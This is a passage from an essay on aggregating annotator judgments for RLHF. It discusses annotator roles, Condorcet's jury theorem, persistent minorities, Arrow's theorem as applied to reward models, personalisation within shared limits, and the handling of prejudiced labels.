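| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | The share holding each view |
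| Authority | A random, representative sample | People want different things | Whatever is fair |

Averaging is easiest to justify when annotators are extending someone else's judgments. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in which the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They selected annotators partly by how well they agreed with the researchers. An outvoted annotator cannot complain that the vote ignored their values, because nobody had asked annotators for their own values.

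Coyne considers extension suitable for matters such as tone, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. But the company then cannot present the result as the public's view, which Coyne warns could make the company seem less responsible for any harm its model causes. On questions that affect many outsiders, extension also leaves the decision to a few designers whom nobody chose.

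Many projects never settle which role they want annotators to play. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", an instruction that leaves unclear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own values. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree, and recommends collecting judgments of different qualities separately, with a suitable role for each. Someone must still decide how much each quality counts, but Coyne points out that a single reward also weighs them implicitly.

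### Eleven annotators and one fact

The case for majority voting as evidence rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If annotators judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger majority vote is more reliable than a smaller one, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With 11 annotators who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

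$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{11-k}\approx 0.92$$

The 92% is an average over close and lopsided votes. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, a 6-to-5 majority has only a 70% chance of being right, the same as a single annotator. A 9-to-2 majority has a 99.7% chance. So even when a question has one right answer, keeping only the majority label discards information about how reliable it is.

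The theorem fails when annotators make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never talk to each other can still err together because they share evidence, concepts or instructions. Suppose 80% of posts are clear, and each annotator is right about them 80% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each annotator is right about those only 30% of the time. Each annotator is then right 70% of the time overall, but the majority vote of 11 annotators is right only 81% of the time. Adding annotators would hardly help, because the majority vote of a very large group would get nearly every clear post right and nearly every misleading post wrong, for a total of about 80%.

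It also fails when a few people know something the rest do not. Suppose three of the 11 annotators always recognise a coded insult against their group, while each of the other eight has a 30% chance of spotting it. At least three of those eight must also spot it for the majority to be right, which happens only 45% of the time, whereas the three alone would always be right. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* cites a 2023 argument that majority votes may be systematically wrong in this way when the targeted group is a minority of the annotators.

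In such cases, proportional representation is a poor remedy. A representative sample of 11 annotators would include about one member of a group that makes up 10% of the population. Coyne argues that when annotators are supposed to identify harms, a wide range of experience matters more than matching the population's makeup.

Like Díaz and colleagues, Fazelpour and Fleisher distinguish belonging to a marginalised group from having the knowledge associated with its position (*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, 2025). *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, adds that comparing insiders with outsiders misses the differences among insiders. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend asking annotators to explain their labels, which could show whether a dissenter has noticed something the others missed.

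If the question is what a community thinks, the answer is how its opinions split. When 40% of its members find a joke offensive, the label "not offensive" misdescribes the community, however many annotators the developer consults.

### A group that loses every vote

When annotators have authority, the legitimacy of a single answer depends on whether the people outvoted have reason to accept it. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature" and sets two conditions for their authority. They must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company must agree to be bound by their decisions. Crowdworkers whom a company recruits for convenience meet neither condition.

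Suppose a project meets both conditions and decides by majority vote. Everyone's vote counts equally, and people who lose on one question can hope to win on another, unless they belong to a persistent minority, a group that always loses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, belonging to such a group can be oppressive even if the majority means well, because the two sides never agree on what good treatment is. The entry also describes the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that democracy has authority because it publicly treats people as equals. By that argument, the vote has less authority over a persistent minority because its members' basic interests are visibly set back.

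A defender of majority rule could reply that equality means an equal vote, and that holding an unpopular opinion doesn't entitle anyone to win. But Saunders argues in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (2010) that an equal say does not require majority rule. Drawing one ballot at random, like the random dictatorship in the Moral Machine case, gives everyone the same chance of deciding. Abizadeh goes further in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), arguing that political equality sometimes requires institutions that limit majorities, such as federalism.

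These arguments give a persistent minority a real complaint, but how serious it is depends on what the votes are about. Someone who always loses votes about bullet points has little to object to. A more serious case comes from a Malaysian youth survey cited in *Hidden Consensus*, in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment across race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. A chatbot that sided with the 49% on this and related questions would keep siding against many of the same people. It could instead set out both positions, and a proportional rule could share out any decisions that do require taking a side.

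Coyne would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on political controversies, and counts who won the 2020 American election as one of them. Who won is a matter of fact, so a vote might settle only whether the chatbot should discuss the subject.

### Diversity for its own sake

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve legitimate differences between annotators as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), not only because it makes models more accurate. Preference datasets are meant to record human values, which differ, so a dataset that shows a consensus where there was none misrepresents those values.

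Xu and colleagues do not want to preserve errors, but they acknowledge that separating errors from real differences is an unsolved problem. In one of their examples, 100 annotators considered whether "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside" implies "Advances in electronics come in waves". Eighty-two said it did, 17 said it neither implied nor contradicted it, and one said it contradicted it. The 17 could reasonably doubt that what is true of technology in general is true of electronics. The one who saw a contradiction probably made a mistake, but the counts cannot prove it.

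Fazelpour and Fleisher offer a narrower standard, under which only relevant disagreement deserves protection. They judge relevance mainly by whether dissent helps a group learn more. This standard gives developers a reason to preserve dissent on factual questions too, but it would not protect a view merely because few people hold it. That is a weakness when the question is about people's preferences rather than facts.

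Xu and colleagues accept that some settings need a single decision, and they cite courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissents. Releasing each annotator's labels likewise makes disagreement in a dataset public, but accountability and the needs of later researchers justify that whether or not diversity is valuable in itself. Whether it is matters more for how a model behaves, where diversity has to be weighed against other values, such as accuracy and safety.

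### Arrow's theorem

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes that models learn each user's preferences instead of pooling everyone's. It begins its case with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. When people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

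- The collective ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their views of C.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that reward models fitted to pooled comparisons violate the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. If the data compare only A and B, A wins. With C included, A wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, for a total of 1.10. B wins 45% against A and all of its comparisons with C, for a total of 1.45. So the reward model now puts B first, even though no annotator has changed their preference between A and B.

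The personalisation paper calls the theorem only a "conceptual motivation", because Arrow's proof concerns rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits continuous scores to people's choices. It concludes that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values. That is sound, but the paper's later reference to "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation" does not follow, because a developer can have good reasons for giving up one of the conditions. In the example, giving up independence leads to B, which nobody ranks last.

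Arrow's theorem is also a poor guide to when minorities lose. With two options, majority voting meets all four conditions, yet a fixed bloc of 45% of voters loses every vote. Averaging people's scores, as in the Moral Machine proposal, falls outside the theorem because scores record how strongly people feel. But averaging again requires everyone's scores to be on a common scale.

### Personal answers within shared limits

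The case for personalisation does not depend on Arrow's theorem. An engineer fixing a program and a student learning to write one may want different explanations, and neither is worse off if the other gets a suitable answer. The only reason to give both the same answer is convenience. The paper reports that personalised models outperformed others by 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks, but it does not show whether people with unusual preferences gained as much as everyone else.

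Personalisation also creates risks that pooling does not. A system with information about a person's values and weaknesses can more easily manipulate that person. It may infer their health status or political views from harmless-looking preferences, and it may keep confirming what they already believe. The paper argues that pooled models influence opinion too. It cites a finding that heavy use of language models led to almost 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

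Its solution is to personalise within limits. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely, and answers on value-laden topics can vary with safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties must stay the same for everyone.

This reduces the need for pooled decisions but does not end it, because people disagree about what counts as harm to others. Letting a group's members choose the chatbot's tone is little compensation if they are always outvoted on where the limits lie. The paper suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, which again raises Coyne's question of who has the authority to decide.

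### Prejudiced judgments

Some minority judgments may deserve no influence. Li and colleagues cite evidence that annotators' beliefs systematically affect how toxic they consider a text. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with racist abuse may be careful, sincere and consistent. Checks for non-attitudes would not remove that annotator's judgments, and a method that protects distinct clusters might amplify them.

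Saunders argues that excluding a group such as the Ku Klux Klan can be justified because its policies are unjust, not because it is small. By that standard, a prejudice is no more acceptable when most annotators share it. *Hidden Consensus* defines a valid answer as one that is acceptable from a legitimate point of view, but in practice it relies mainly on whether two out of three people support the answer. Its researchers labeled some answers as opposing LGBTQ symbols, and support from two people cannot show whether such an answer is legitimate.

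Christiano's principle of public equality offers one way to decide which judgments to rule out. Under this principle, a persistent minority can complain because the process fails to treat its members as equals. For the same reason, decisions that treat others as inferiors have no authority, whoever supports them. The principle would rule out a judgment that abuse of an ethnic group is harmless because of who the victims are, but not an unpopular opinion about immigration policy. Many real cases lie between these two, and a developer could easily call a view prejudiced because it is inconvenient.

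How a developer should treat prejudiced labels also depends on why it collected them. A survey of what a community finds offensive has to include them, or it will make the community look more tolerant than it is, but a system that decides which posts to remove can ignore them. Keeping the ignored labels in the released data, with the reason for giving them no weight, would let outsiders check whether the developer has excluded prejudice or only disagreement.
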